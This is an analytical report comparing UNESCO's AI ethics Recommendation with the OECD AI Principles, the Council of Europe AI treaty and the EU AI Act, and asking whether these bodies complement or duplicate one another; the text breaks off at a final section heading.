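# UNESCO's relations with the OECD, the Council of Europe and the European Union on AI governance

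## The four organisations and their AI instruments

UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the European Union have each adopted general rules or principles for artificial intelligence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies, adopted its principles in May 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The European Union passed its AI Act in June 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024.

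The four texts address many of the same issues, and many of the same governments back them. France belongs to all four organisations, but Kenya belongs only to UNESCO. The bodies may complement one another, each doing what the others cannot, or they may duplicate each other's work and compete for the attention of the same ministries. Which is closer to the truth depends a good deal on whom each body represents and on the legal effect of its text.

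### Recommendation, treaty and regulation

UNESCO and the OECD both issued their AI texts as recommendations. Governments formally adopt a recommendation, usually after long negotiation over the wording, but take on no legal duty to follow it, which is why lawyers call such standards soft law. A government that ignores a recommendation may have to explain itself to its peers, but no court will hear a case about it. UNESCO's member states agreed to apply its text "on a voluntary basis". Article 5 of the OECD's founding convention allows the organisation either to take decisions that bind its members or to make recommendations to them, and it chose a recommendation for AI.

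A treaty creates obligations under international law, but only for the states (or organisations, such as the EU) that consent to it. A state normally signs first, to signal that it intends to join, and is bound once it ratifies, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. Most treaties also need a minimum number of ratifications before their obligations apply to anyone, including the states that have already ratified.

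A regulation is a type of EU law that applies directly in all 27 member states, without national parliaments having to pass their own laws. Authorities can enforce it against companies as well as public bodies. A treaty usually applies to companies only through laws that each party passes or already has.

Soft law has the advantage of speed. The OECD adopted its principles one year after deciding to convene experts, and UNESCO adopted its text two years after receiving its mandate. The AI Act took a little over three years from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021, and the Council of Europe's treaty took about four and a half years from the first meetings on whether to have one.

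### UNESCO

UNESCO has 194 member states, far more than any of the other three organisations. Its constitution tasks it with contributing to peace through cooperation in education, science, culture and communication. In November 2019 its General Conference, the assembly of all members, asked the Director-General to prepare a standard on the ethics of AI. The Conference adopted the standard on 23 November 2021.

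Accounts of the UNESCO Recommendation usually mention its adoption by 193 states, which was UNESCO's entire membership at the time. The General Conference acts for all members, so no state had to sign or ratify anything, and the figure does not measure how many governments intended to change their laws. The United States was not a member in 2021. It rejoined in 2023, and in July 2025 it announced that it would leave again at the end of December 2026.

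UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) begins with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful and just societies. Ten principles, such as transparency, human oversight and proportionality, then put these values into a form that a ministry could apply. The longest part sets out actions for governments in eleven policy areas, including data policy and governance, education, labour markets, health and the environment. The OECD's public database of AI policies summarises these areas in its entry on the UNESCO text, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

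The text mainly addresses states, both as users of AI and as lawmakers, but also offers guidance to companies, universities and individual engineers. It pays particular attention to low- and middle-income countries, which it describes as "underrepresented in the AI ethics debate". None of the other three organisations has a membership broad enough to correct this underrepresentation on its own.

UNESCO has since built two tools to help governments apply the text. The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a questionnaire for judging how prepared a country is to govern AI. According to RTR, the Austrian communications regulator, its questions cover law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. The Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) is a voluntary method for examining a single AI system. Member states report to UNESCO every four years on what they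 have done, but UNESCO cannot penalise those that have done little.

### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD has 38 members and works to compare and coordinate economic policy, mostly through statistics, policy reviews and agreed standards. In May 2018 its committee on digital policy decided to form an expert group on AI, which grew to more than 50 people from government, business, trade unions, academia and civil society. The group met four times. Ministers adopted the resulting text on 22 May 2019, and it became the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

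The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is much shorter than UNESCO's text. It has five principles for everyone involved with AI: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness and safety; and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments, on research funding, the wider AI ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. The preamble includes a commercial motive, as the ministers hoped to turn trustworthiness into a "competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

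The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the principles cover systems that generate content. On 3 May 2024 it added language on misinformation and misuse, a call for ways to override or shut down systems that risk causing undue harm, and an explicit reference to environmental sustainability. The same committee reports to the OECD's governing Council on how the principles are working, and its first such report, in 2024, led to that year's changes. UNESCO has not revised its Recommendation since 2021.

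Countries outside the OECD can adhere to the principles. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) listed 42 adherents at the launch: the OECD's 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. By July 2021 there were 46 adherent governments, according to White & Case's *AI Watch*, a law firm's tracker of AI rules. The principles also reached a much wider political audience through the G20, which includes China, India and Russia. Its leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's in June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its text and more than two years before UNESCO had one.

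The OECD also absorbed the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which grew out of a 2018 proposal by France and Canada for an international panel on AI. Its founders launched it in June 2020 to bring governments and experts together on practical projects, with a secretariat at the OECD. UNESCO also has a seat in it. In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, the OECD and GPAI combined their work on AI in a single partnership under the GPAI name. It began with the European Union and 44 countries, which were the OECD's members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the number of countries to 46. The merger added only a few members from the developing world to the OECD's work on AI.

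### The Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, based in Strasbourg, has 46 members, including all 27 EU states and countries such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Türkiye and Ukraine. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. It cannot legislate for its members. Its strongest instrument is the treaty, which each state can choose whether to join.

The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, requires parties to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. One committee began studying whether such a treaty was feasible in 2019, and a second began negotiating the text in 2022. All 46 members took part in the negotiations, as did the European Union, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the United States and several other non-members. UNESCO and the OECD also sent representatives, according to the list of participants in the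 Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Countries outside Europe may join, whether or not they helped to write it.

The convention has gained signatories steadily, but only one has ratified it. The Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026. Fifteen are members of the Council of Europe, the most recent being Albania, which signed in June 2026. Five are other states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The remaining signatory is the European Union, which signed on behalf of its member states and ratified the convention on 15 May 2026.

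The treaty is therefore not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. At least four more signatories must ratify. Because EU states have left the matter to the Union, the three member ratifications will in practice have to come from the 19 members outside it, four of which (Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye) have not signed. Switzerland has decided to ratify, but its government will not consult on the necessary legislation until spring 2027, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a web page by OFCOM, the Swiss communications office. The treaty could still enter into force quickly if a few smaller states ratified at about the same time, but the register shows no sign of this yet.

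Once in force, the treaty would cover public authorities and private actors working for them. For the rest of the private sector, the Council of Europe explains, a party may either apply the treaty's provisions directly or take other measures to the same end. Norway has declared that it will apply them directly, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. A Conference of the Parties, made up of officials from the states that have joined, would review each party's compliance. The Council of Europe has also produced HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing the risks of an AI system, which governments and companies can use whether or not the treaty is in force.

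### The European Union

Of the four organisations, only the European Union can make law. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU (the Union's ministers, a separate body from the Council of Europe) adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024. The Act applies to those who supply or use AI systems in the EU, including suppliers based elsewhere, such as a Californian company with customers in Germany.

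The AI Act imposes stricter duties on AI that poses greater risks. It bans some practices outright, such as social scoring and manipulation that causes serious harm. High-risk systems are allowed, but their suppliers must manage risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. These systems include those used for sorting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and some police work, along with AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and toys. A third tier is subject to transparency duties, so that people know, for example, that they are dealing with a chatbot. Most AI falls outside these tiers and has few or no new duties. Separate rules cover the general-purpose models that many other products are built on. National authorities and the European Commission share enforcement, and the largest fines reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever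 is higher.

These rules take effect in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The duties for high-risk AI, which make up most of the law's detailed requirements, were due to follow in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, delayed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

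The EU also uses the AI Act to carry out the Council of Europe's treaty. When it ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply it to private actors through the Act. In their decision to conclude the treaty, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the ministers observed that the two texts largely coincide in scope and substance. Companies in the EU can therefore expect little new from the treaty.

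In December 2026, the two voluntary texts are fully in operation. The binding treaty awaits ratifications, and the AI Act, which is also binding, applies only in part.

| Organisation and text | Members | Legal force | Who is bound | Monitoring | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | 194 states (193 at adoption) | Soft law | Nobody; guidance for member states and AI actors | Reports by member states every four years | In effect since November 2021 |
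| OECD AI Principles (2019) | 38 states; 46 adherents by July 2021 | Soft law | Nobody; political commitment by adherents | Committee reports to the OECD Council | In effect; revised in 2023 and 2024 |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention (2024) | 46 states; treaty open to others | Treaty | Parties, once it is in force | Conference of the Parties, once it is in force | 21 signatories, one ratification (October 2026); not in force |
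| EU AI Act (2024) | 27 states | Directly binding regulation | Suppliers and users of AI in the EU, public and private | National authorities and the European Commission, with fines | Partly applicable; high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 |

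## The case that the four bodies complement one another

The four organisations present their parallel work on AI as a division of labour. Their mandates differ, so each can supply something the others lack. UNESCO has near-universal membership and an ethics mandate, while the OECD has statistics and policy analysts. The Council of Europe has a human rights treaty that countries on any continent may join, and the European Union has law that it can enforce with fines. The OECD's *GlobalPolicy.AI unites the work of eight international organisations on artificial intelligence* described the OECD and seven partners as having "complementary mandates", and the Council of Europe has used the same phrase.

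Some of this division shows in practice. The preliminary report of a new UN scientific panel on AI, published in July 2026, drew on the OECD's AI incidents monitor and policy observatory, among other resources, so the panel did not have to collect the same data itself. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN AI Advisory Body, a group of experts convened by the Secretary-General, suggested that within the UN system UNESCO should cover "ethics and governance capacity". It proposed the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and the UN human rights office for accountability under existing human rights law.

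### How many countries take part

UNESCO's strongest claim is its reach, and a count in the same United Nations report supports it. The experts checked which countries were party to a sample of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD AI Principles, the G20's AI principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's treaty, and statements from GPAI (2022), the G7 (2023) and the AI summits at Bletchley Park (2023) and Seoul (2024). Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven. Another 68 countries were party to at least one, and 118 were party to none, most of them in Africa, Asia and the Pacific.

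| UN regional group | Countries | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |

The figure of seven has limited meaning, because one of the sampled texts was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have been party to all the texts. The figure of 118 is more informative, but it depends on how the experts counted. They treated a country as party to a text only if the country itself had endorsed it or, in the case of the treaty, taken part in the drafting. Membership of the EU or the African Union was not enough. They also left out regional initiatives, two General Assembly resolutions and the UNESCO Recommendation.

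Adding the Recommendation would have reduced the 118 to zero, because all of these countries belonged to UNESCO when it adopted the text. The comparison slightly favours UNESCO, because its members did not have to sign up individually, whereas the governments at Bletchley Park did. Even so, most countries took part in adopting only one of the four organisations' instruments, the UNESCO text.

Brookings' *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* criticised the count, arguing that G7 members had good reason to take the lead because AI has advanced the most in their countries. Slides from the UN AI Advisory Body lend this some support, showing that only nine of the 118 countries ranked among the top 60 AI nations. But countries that import AI systems also need rules for using them and officials who can judge what a supplier is offering. UNESCO can work with those governments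 without first admitting them to anything.

### From soft law to binding law

Another argument is that the four texts are stages in a process. Governments can agree on principles fairly quickly because breaking them carries no legal penalty. As they apply the principles, they agree on common terms, find the gaps in their existing laws and put an office in charge of AI. Binding rules are then easier to write and for parliaments to accept.

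In October 2023 UNESCO was helping more than fifty countries apply the Recommendation, according to *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023), an announcement by the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI). By UNESCO's account, the work begins with an assessment of how a country governs AI. Recommendations and an action plan follow, and these can lead the government to amend existing laws or draft new ones.

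On this view, the non-binding texts also depend on the binding ones. When the UN advisory body consulted governments, companies and civil society on possible international functions for AI governance, the feedback was that treaty obligations would have to come before any international system of verification or enforcement, and that the case for such a system had not yet been made. UNESCO can ask its members to report, but only a treaty or national laws could give anyone the power to inspect.

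For UNESCO, the dates in Europe fit this argument poorly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation, and the Council of Europe began studying a possible treaty in 2019. The OECD's work more plausibly prepared the way for European rules, since both the AI Act and the Framework Convention closely follow its definition of an AI system.

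UNESCO's claim is more plausible in countries that had few rules on AI to begin with. Gabon completed the Readiness Assessment Methodology in 2024, and its government has since set up a national technical committee on AI and started work on a national strategy, according to *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026), a UNESCO article republished by SUFE, a university in Shanghai. Both steps are what the argument predicts, but neither is a law, and a government can stop there without creating new duties for anyone.

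### Shared platforms and observer seats

All four organisations take part in GlobalPolicy.AI, a website that opened in 2021 to give policymakers a single point of access to their work on AI. Its eight partners are UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe, two EU bodies (the European Commission and the Fundamental Rights Agency), the UN, the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. The OECD contributes news and information about its principles, its network of experts and its policy observatory.

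The partners also met on 4 March 2024, at the Council of Europe's Paris office and online (Council of Europe, 2024). They described their current work, and an official from the treaty committee's secretariat updated them on the negotiations and on the method that became HUDERIA. The committee finished the treaty text later that month, after two years of talks, so the meeting came too late to change much in it. The Council of Europe reports no decisions or joint plans from the meeting, and it is unclear whether the group has met since.

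The meeting may still have helped some officials avoid surprises. The UN is a partner in GlobalPolicy.AI, but the meeting did not satisfy its advisory body, which wrote six months later that effective links between the international initiatives in its sample and other regional initiatives were "not assured".

UNESCO has also held seats in bodies run by the other organisations. In December 2020 it joined GPAI's Council and Steering Committee as an observer, with the right to take part in discussions. The OECD was the only other international institution with this position, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*. At the GPAI Council's first meeting, Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences, asked members to connect GPAI's work with the Recommendation, which UNESCO was still drafting,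 and offered to help bring African countries into the partnership.

That offer is one way to judge what the seat achieved. GPAI had 15 founding members, none of them African. In February 2026 the enlarged partnership had 46 countries, of which only Senegal was in sub-Saharan Africa, and there is no sign that UNESCO's offer played any part in its joining. It is unclear whether UNESCO kept the same rights after GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI.

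UNESCO may send representatives to the Council of Europe's committee on AI, but they may not vote. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* describes the same arrangement for the OECD, the EU and observer states such as Japan. Delegates without a vote can still propose wording or warn that a draft conflicts with an existing text. UNESCO therefore had a chance to do both while the treaty was open to change, though attendance alone does not show that it succeeded.

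UNESCO's interest may also have faded once the text was complete. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2025) for the committee's November 2025 meeting names four officials from the European Commission but no delegate from UNESCO or the OECD, though one meeting is weak evidence. The list also shows that the Council of Europe can reach beyond Europe without UNESCO's help. The committee held a hearing with officials from Brazil, Malaysia, South Korea and Tunisia, among others, and Ghana and five Latin American countries attended as observers.

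### The G7 toolkit

The OECD and UNESCO jointly wrote a guide to using AI in government, the *G7 Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024). Italy held the G7 presidency that year, and the group's digital ministers welcomed plans for the toolkit in March. Italy sent the members a questionnaire of 21 questions in April, and the two organisations combined the answers with their own earlier research. Ministers launched the toolkit in Como on 15 October.

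The toolkit covers national strategies, the division of responsibility between ministries, safeguards, procurement, skills and data. It also follows an AI project from the first idea through testing to wider use, and includes examples such as an Italian system that sorts certified email. The heads of the OECD and UNESCO signed the preface. The OECD supplied frameworks for digital skills, data governance and investment, and UNESCO supplied the Ethical Impact Assessment, which suggests a real division of labour. Separate boxes explain the OECD AI Principles, the UNESCO Recommendation and the AI Act, so an official can read about all three in one place.

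The toolkit is better evidence of cooperation than a shared website, since two secretariats had to agree on a single text. But the G7 was an odd audience for UNESCO. Its members are the seven countries that were party to every initiative in the UN's sample, and they need introductory guidance less than almost any other country. The project drew on UNESCO's knowledge of ethics but made little use of its global reach. It is unknown whether any G7 government changed its practice because of the toolkit.

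### Training the supervisors of the AI Act

The strongest evidence that the four bodies complement one another is a project in which UNESCO helped national authorities prepare to enforce the EU's AI Act, which required new skills and new ways of working together. The Dutch regulator RDI was better prepared than most. According to the Dutch technology magazine Computable, it chaired a European working group of AI supervisors that had worked with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency since 2020.

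RDI, UNESCO and the Commission launched the project "Supervising AI by Competent Authorities" in The Hague on 5 October 2023. UNESCO agreed to study how authorities in Europe and elsewhere supervise AI, write case studies and run training. RDI would introduce UNESCO to its counterparts in other EU countries, comment on drafts and promote the finished material. The Commission paid for the project through a fund that helps member states carry out reforms, and agreed to help extend the work to other interested countries.

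The work ran from December 2023 to December 2025. European Commission's *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities*, the project's official page, divides it into three phases:

1. UNESCO mapped and analysed how authorities supervise AI, inside and outside the EU.
2. It trained officials and developed case studies and practical tools for them.
3. It consulted regulators, researchers and others in order to draw up recommendations on how supervision should operate.

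More than 700 civil servants from over 15 member states attended training in person. UNESCO and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, prepared eight specialised course modules, which drew more than 200 registrations. The project also produced three case studies, on an algorithm that determines unemployment benefits, a chatbot for public bodies and the AI Act's rules on labelling. Other materials included a map of the steps for complying with the Act, a training toolkit and a board game called *Red Flag Rising*.

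In May 2025 UNESCO held a roundtable in Paris for supervisors and researchers. *Expert roundtable on AI for competent authorities*, an announcement by the Sorbonne's AI centre, SCAI, described it as a "collaborative forum for peer exchanges" rather than a set of conventional panels. UNESCO's programme shows how the same experts move between the organisations. Peggy Valcke of the Belgian telecoms regulator was due to moderate a session with Maria Avramidou of the European Data Protection Supervisor and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. All three were also listed for the Council of Europe's committee meeting that November. This kind of cooperation may matter more than a formal seat, although it leaves few records.

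Each partner gained from the arrangement. The EU had a law and money but needed teaching material and comparisons from abroad. UNESCO had the staff to produce these and a text its members had already agreed on, but it could not compel companies to act. The Commission has since paid for similar work outside Europe. According to AI Spectrum India's *UNESCO Trains Egyptian Civil Servants in Responsible AI Governance* (2026), the Commission funded a three-part course for Egyptian officials between March and May 2026, linked to UNESCO's readiness assessment of the country.

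### A network beyond Europe

The European Commission also credits the project with helping to create a wider body, the Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities (GNAIS), which UNESCO launched in Bangkok on 26 June 2025. The network lets public authorities share cases, training and supervisory methods. Members had met behind closed doors two days earlier to discuss its priorities, according to the CNPD (2025), Luxembourg's data protection authority. At a later meeting in Paris, which the Saudi newspaper Okaz described as the network's first, members reviewed its terms of reference and work plans and considered a proposal from RDI for organising sub-groups. RDI's involvement directly links the EU project to the network.

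The network's members elected Luxembourg's CNPD as co-chair alongside the Saudi Data and AI Authority. The two would be unlikely to lead together elsewhere, since Saudi Arabia belongs to neither the EU nor the Council of Europe and joined GPAI only in February 2026. Their common ground must be modest, because Luxembourg has to apply the AI Act and Saudi Arabia does not. UNESCO hopes for a "gradual convergence of regulatory approaches", but the network does not require members to change their rules.

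The network does not yet have UNESCO's reach. On 31 March 2026, UNESCO held an information session in Libreville to interest Gabonese authorities in joining. A UNESCO official there said Gabon would be the first French-speaking African country to join.

### Does exchanging information improve supervision?

Sceptics can fairly object that nearly everything in this record is an exchange of information. Officials have described their work to one another, attended courses and written guides. The supervision project has the best figures, but they measure attendance and satisfaction. The Commission, which paid for the project it was assessing, reports that 97% of respondents said the training met their needs and that all of them said the case studies improved their understanding. It does not say how many people responded, and people who have just enjoyed a course are poor judges of whether it will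 improve their work a year later.

Supervisors have to learn before they can enforce, particularly under a law that raises similar questions for authorities in 27 countries. An inspector who has worked through a realistic case with colleagues from abroad should be less likely to miss a problem or to interpret the same rule differently from them. UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), a collection of papers from the roundtable, makes this argument for learning among peers. However, one of its examples is the European working group that RDI was chairing before UNESCO became involved. That example supports exchange among regulators, but it does not show that they needed UNESCO to organise it. UNESCO's own contribution has to come from the quality of its materials and its contacts outside the EU.

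Better evidence would be how many systems the authorities inspect, whether courts uphold their decisions, and whether two countries treat the same product alike. Little of this evidence can exist yet, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. By then the project will have been over for two years, and some of the 700 people it trained will have moved to other jobs.

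## The case that they duplicate and compete

The joint projects are small compared with what each organisation does alone. UNESCO and the OECD both advise governments on national AI strategies, collect information about national policies and present their own principles as the starting point. On the opposing view, such efforts interfere with each other by dividing the available money and expertise, giving governments a choice of rules, and asking the same few officials to deal with several organisations at once.

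### Fragmentation and the choice of forum

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) give the fullest academic version of this argument in *Global AI governance*. They call the present system a weak "regime complex", meaning a group of institutions that cover related problems but have no hierarchy and few links between them. This hardly matters for some problems, such as autonomous weapons and risk-management standards for businesses, where the UN's talks on the first don't need to be coordinated with a committee's work on the second. But Roberts and colleagues think that general principles for AI do need coordination, and that separate efforts to write them have led to "detrimental fragmentation". UNESCO and the OECD have both written such principles.

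When several bodies cover the same subject, none has final authority, so a government or company can follow whichever rules suit it. This practice is known as forum shopping. Roberts and colleagues take their example from technical standards, where companies can choose between the International Organization for Standardization, the International Telecommunication Union and others. They do not document a government choosing between UNESCO's text and the OECD's in this way, and a government would gain little by doing so because it can ignore either one without penalty. Forum shopping is a more serious risk where one of the texts is binding. A government that does not want to ratify the Council of Europe's treaty could cite its support for UNESCO's Recommendation as proof that it already takes AI governance seriously.

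Overlap also takes up people's time. Roberts and colleagues worry about civil society groups that cannot afford to attend every forum. The same reasoning applies to small administrations, where one official may have to answer questionnaires from several organisations. The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence, a group attached to the UN's Internet Governance Forum, has asked for stronger coordination between existing initiatives and practical help for countries with limited resources, according to CADE's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence calls for implementation-focused UN AI governance process*. The burden is plausible, but neither source measures it.

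The OECD accepts part of the argument. In April 2026 it told the United Nations that differences in definitions, risk categories and reporting requirements can raise companies' costs, make AI harder to use across borders and weaken efforts to reduce risk (OECD, 2026). It added that inconsistent rules may slow the spread of useful AI, particularly among small firms and public bodies.

Much of this writing concerns the field as a whole. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (2026), for example, describes global AI governance as "increasingly fragmented". Roberts and colleagues discuss UNESCO specifically, but they criticise weak uptake. They write that fewer than a quarter of the countries that adopted the Recommendation had worked with UNESCO on its policy tools, and that the rest faced no consequences. Their figure comes from March 2023, 16 months after adoption.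 By October 2023 UNESCO was helping more than fifty countries, just over a quarter of the 193 that had adopted the Recommendation. Low uptake is a weakness, but it could come from a lack of money or interest, and it does not show that the OECD was drawing countries away.

### Rival tools for the same ministries

Duplication is easier to find in the tools UNESCO and the OECD offer governments. UNESCO has its Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) and publishes the resulting country profiles on its Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory. The OECD has run its own AI Policy Observatory since 2020 and is adding an AI Policy Toolkit and an AI Index.

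| Tool | What it covers | Who supplies the information | Reach and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's RAM | A country's readiness to govern AI: law, society and culture, economy, science and education, infrastructure | National experts and officials, with UNESCO's help | UNESCO was helping more than 50 countries apply the Recommendation in October 2023, not all of which had completed the RAM |
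| OECD Policy Navigator (part of its observatory) | National strategies, laws and other AI policies | OECD database; governments check the entries | More than 2,200 initiatives from over 88 jurisdictions and organisations |
| OECD AI Policy Toolkit | How closely a government's policies match the OECD AI Principles, with advice on what to do next | Governments assess themselves | Forthcoming as of April 2026 |
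| OECD AI Index | Research, investment, innovation, talent, adoption and policy | The OECD, from internationally comparable indicators | Interactive version due towards the end of 2026 |

The Policy Navigator and the RAM do different jobs. An official in Nairobi can use the Navigator to find out which countries have passed a law on facial recognition, but not whether her own ministry has the staff to enforce one, which is closer to the RAM's purpose. The AI Index overlaps with the RAM a little more, since both cover research and the economy. But an index uses the same indicators everywhere so that readers can compare countries, whereas a readiness assessment is meant to help one government decide what to fix.

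The AI Policy Toolkit comes much closer to UNESCO's work. Like the RAM, it combines an assessment of a government's current position with advice on what to do next. The main difference is that the Toolkit is based on the OECD AI Principles and the RAM on the UNESCO Recommendation. The OECD has developed the Toolkit through workshops with people from Africa, Asia, Europe, and Latin America and the Caribbean, and says that it will suit countries with different capacities. Most of the countries that need such help belong to UNESCO and not to the OECD. A ministry that has just finished one assessment could reasonably question the need for another.

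Sharing data would remove much of the waste. A government's answers about its laws, institutions and infrastructure should be useful to both organisations, whatever principles they then apply. The OECD's database already has an entry on the UNESCO Recommendation, but there is no sign that the OECD's tools use RAM results or that UNESCO's assessors start from the OECD's records. When the OECD described its toolkit to the UN, it did not mention the RAM.

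### Four claims to be first

Each organisation also claims to have adopted the first instrument of its kind: the OECD the first intergovernmental standard on AI, UNESCO the first global standard on the ethics of AI, the Council of Europe the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and the European Union the first comprehensive law on AI.

All four claims can be true, because each has a different qualifier. UNESCO's depends mostly on the word "global". It was not the first to give governments ethical guidance, since the OECD's principles already covered human rights, transparency and accountability in 2019, but only 42 countries had adhered to those principles at their launch. The EU's claim depends on the word "comprehensive", since China had issued binding rules on generative AI in 2023, a year before the AI Act. The Council of Europe was the first to open an AI treaty for signature,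 though the treaty does not yet bind anyone.

The slogans do little harm in themselves, but they suggest that each secretariat wants credit for founding the field, which gives it a reason to promote its own text over the other organisations'.

### The United States leaves UNESCO and stays in the OECD

Governments can favour one organisation over another for reasons unrelated to AI. The United States is due to leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026 but remains a member of the OECD. When the State Department announced the decision in July 2025, it accused UNESCO of promoting divisive social and cultural causes and of giving too much attention to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It also objected to UNESCO's admission of Palestine as a member state and to what it called anti-Israel rhetoric within the organisation.

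None of these reasons concerns AI, so the withdrawal is a poor example of a government choosing a forum for its weaker AI rules. Its effect may still be similar. American officials will have a vote on the OECD's AI work but not on UNESCO's, so they will probably put their effort into the OECD's. China belongs to UNESCO but not to the OECD. Roberts and colleagues saw China's absence from GPAI as an early sign of two separate systems. From January, neither UNESCO nor the OECD will have both leading AI powers as members.

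UNESCO has lost major funding before. The United States and Israel stopped paying their contributions, about 22% of the regular budget, in 2011 after UNESCO admitted Palestine. Goitsemang (2026), in *Review of management and administration*, a study for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, reports that UNESCO lost about $75 million that year and had to cut about $188 million, or 29%, over the next two years. It reduced its staff, cancelled or postponed activities, and turned to voluntary contributions.

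That shift has made the coming loss proportionally smaller. The regular budget for 2024–2025 was $685 million, and voluntary contributions were almost $1.1 billion. The American share of the regular budget is again 22%, or about $150 million over two years, which is 8% of UNESCO's total resources. But UNESCO can spend the regular budget as it chooses. MOPAN (2025), an assessment of UNESCO by a network of governments that review the international organisations they fund, found that every voluntary contribution came with some restriction on its use, so UNESCO cannot freely use those contributions to replace the American money.

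The effect on UNESCO's AI work is uncertain. Goitsemang expects the loss to fall hardest on programmes that the United States has supported, such as education, heritage and freedom of expression. The social and human sciences sector, which is responsible for the AI Recommendation, had only 5.4% of the programme budget in 2022–2023, or about $59 million for all its work over two years. Projects with their own donors should survive, but the permanent staff who answer governments' questions between projects seem more at risk.

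### Competition for money, and what outside reviewers found

The strongest figure on competition comes from UNESCO's field offices, where 73% of representatives told Goitsemang's team that they competed with other UN entities for funding. The figure covers education, science and culture as well as AI. Because it concerns competition within the UN, it does not support the idea that UNESCO is losing money to the OECD or the Council of Europe.

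The European Union gave UNESCO $69.1 million in voluntary contributions in 2022–2023, more than any other donor except Sweden, Italy and Norway. UNESCO therefore has reason to help the EU, as it did by training supervisors for the AI Act, and little reason to compete with it. But UNESCO could become dependent on the EU. If the EU pays for a large share of UNESCO's work on AI, countries elsewhere may suspect that UNESCO is helping to export European rules.

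On AI itself, MOPAN credited UNESCO with "considerable foresight" for starting work on AI ethics early, and praised the Recommendation for coming with diagnostic tools and ways to report progress. MOPAN is unlikely to be biased in UNESCO's favour, since its secretariat has its offices at the OECD, although it is financially independent and sets its own programme.

Both reviews were more critical of UNESCO as a whole. MOPAN found that UNESCO had cut its strategic objectives from nine to four without doing much less, and warned that member states risked spreading the organization's resources too thinly. In one category of donor-funded projects, half were worth less than $250,000 each, and together these brought in under a tenth of the money raised. Goitsemang found duplication between headquarters, field offices and UNESCO's institutes. He wrote that UNESCO could be sidelined as other UN bodies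 restructure unless it takes charge of its own reform.

These findings about management weaken UNESCO's case for doing everything itself, though they do not show that its work on AI repeats anyone else's. An organisation this stretched has good reason to use the OECD's data on national policies and spend its own money on work the OECD does not do.

A more direct test is under way at the Council of Europe, where the internal oversight office is evaluating all of the organisation's work on AI, including the treaty and the HUDERIA risk assessment method. The evaluation is meant partly to advise the organisation on how to position that work in future. According to the Council of Europe's *Work Programme 2026-2029 of the Directorate of Internal Oversight* (2026), the office had planned the evaluation for 2025 but carried it over, and evaluations usually take nine to 15 months. In early November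 2026 the Council of Europe still listed this one as ongoing.

### Claiming a role in the UN's Global Dialogue

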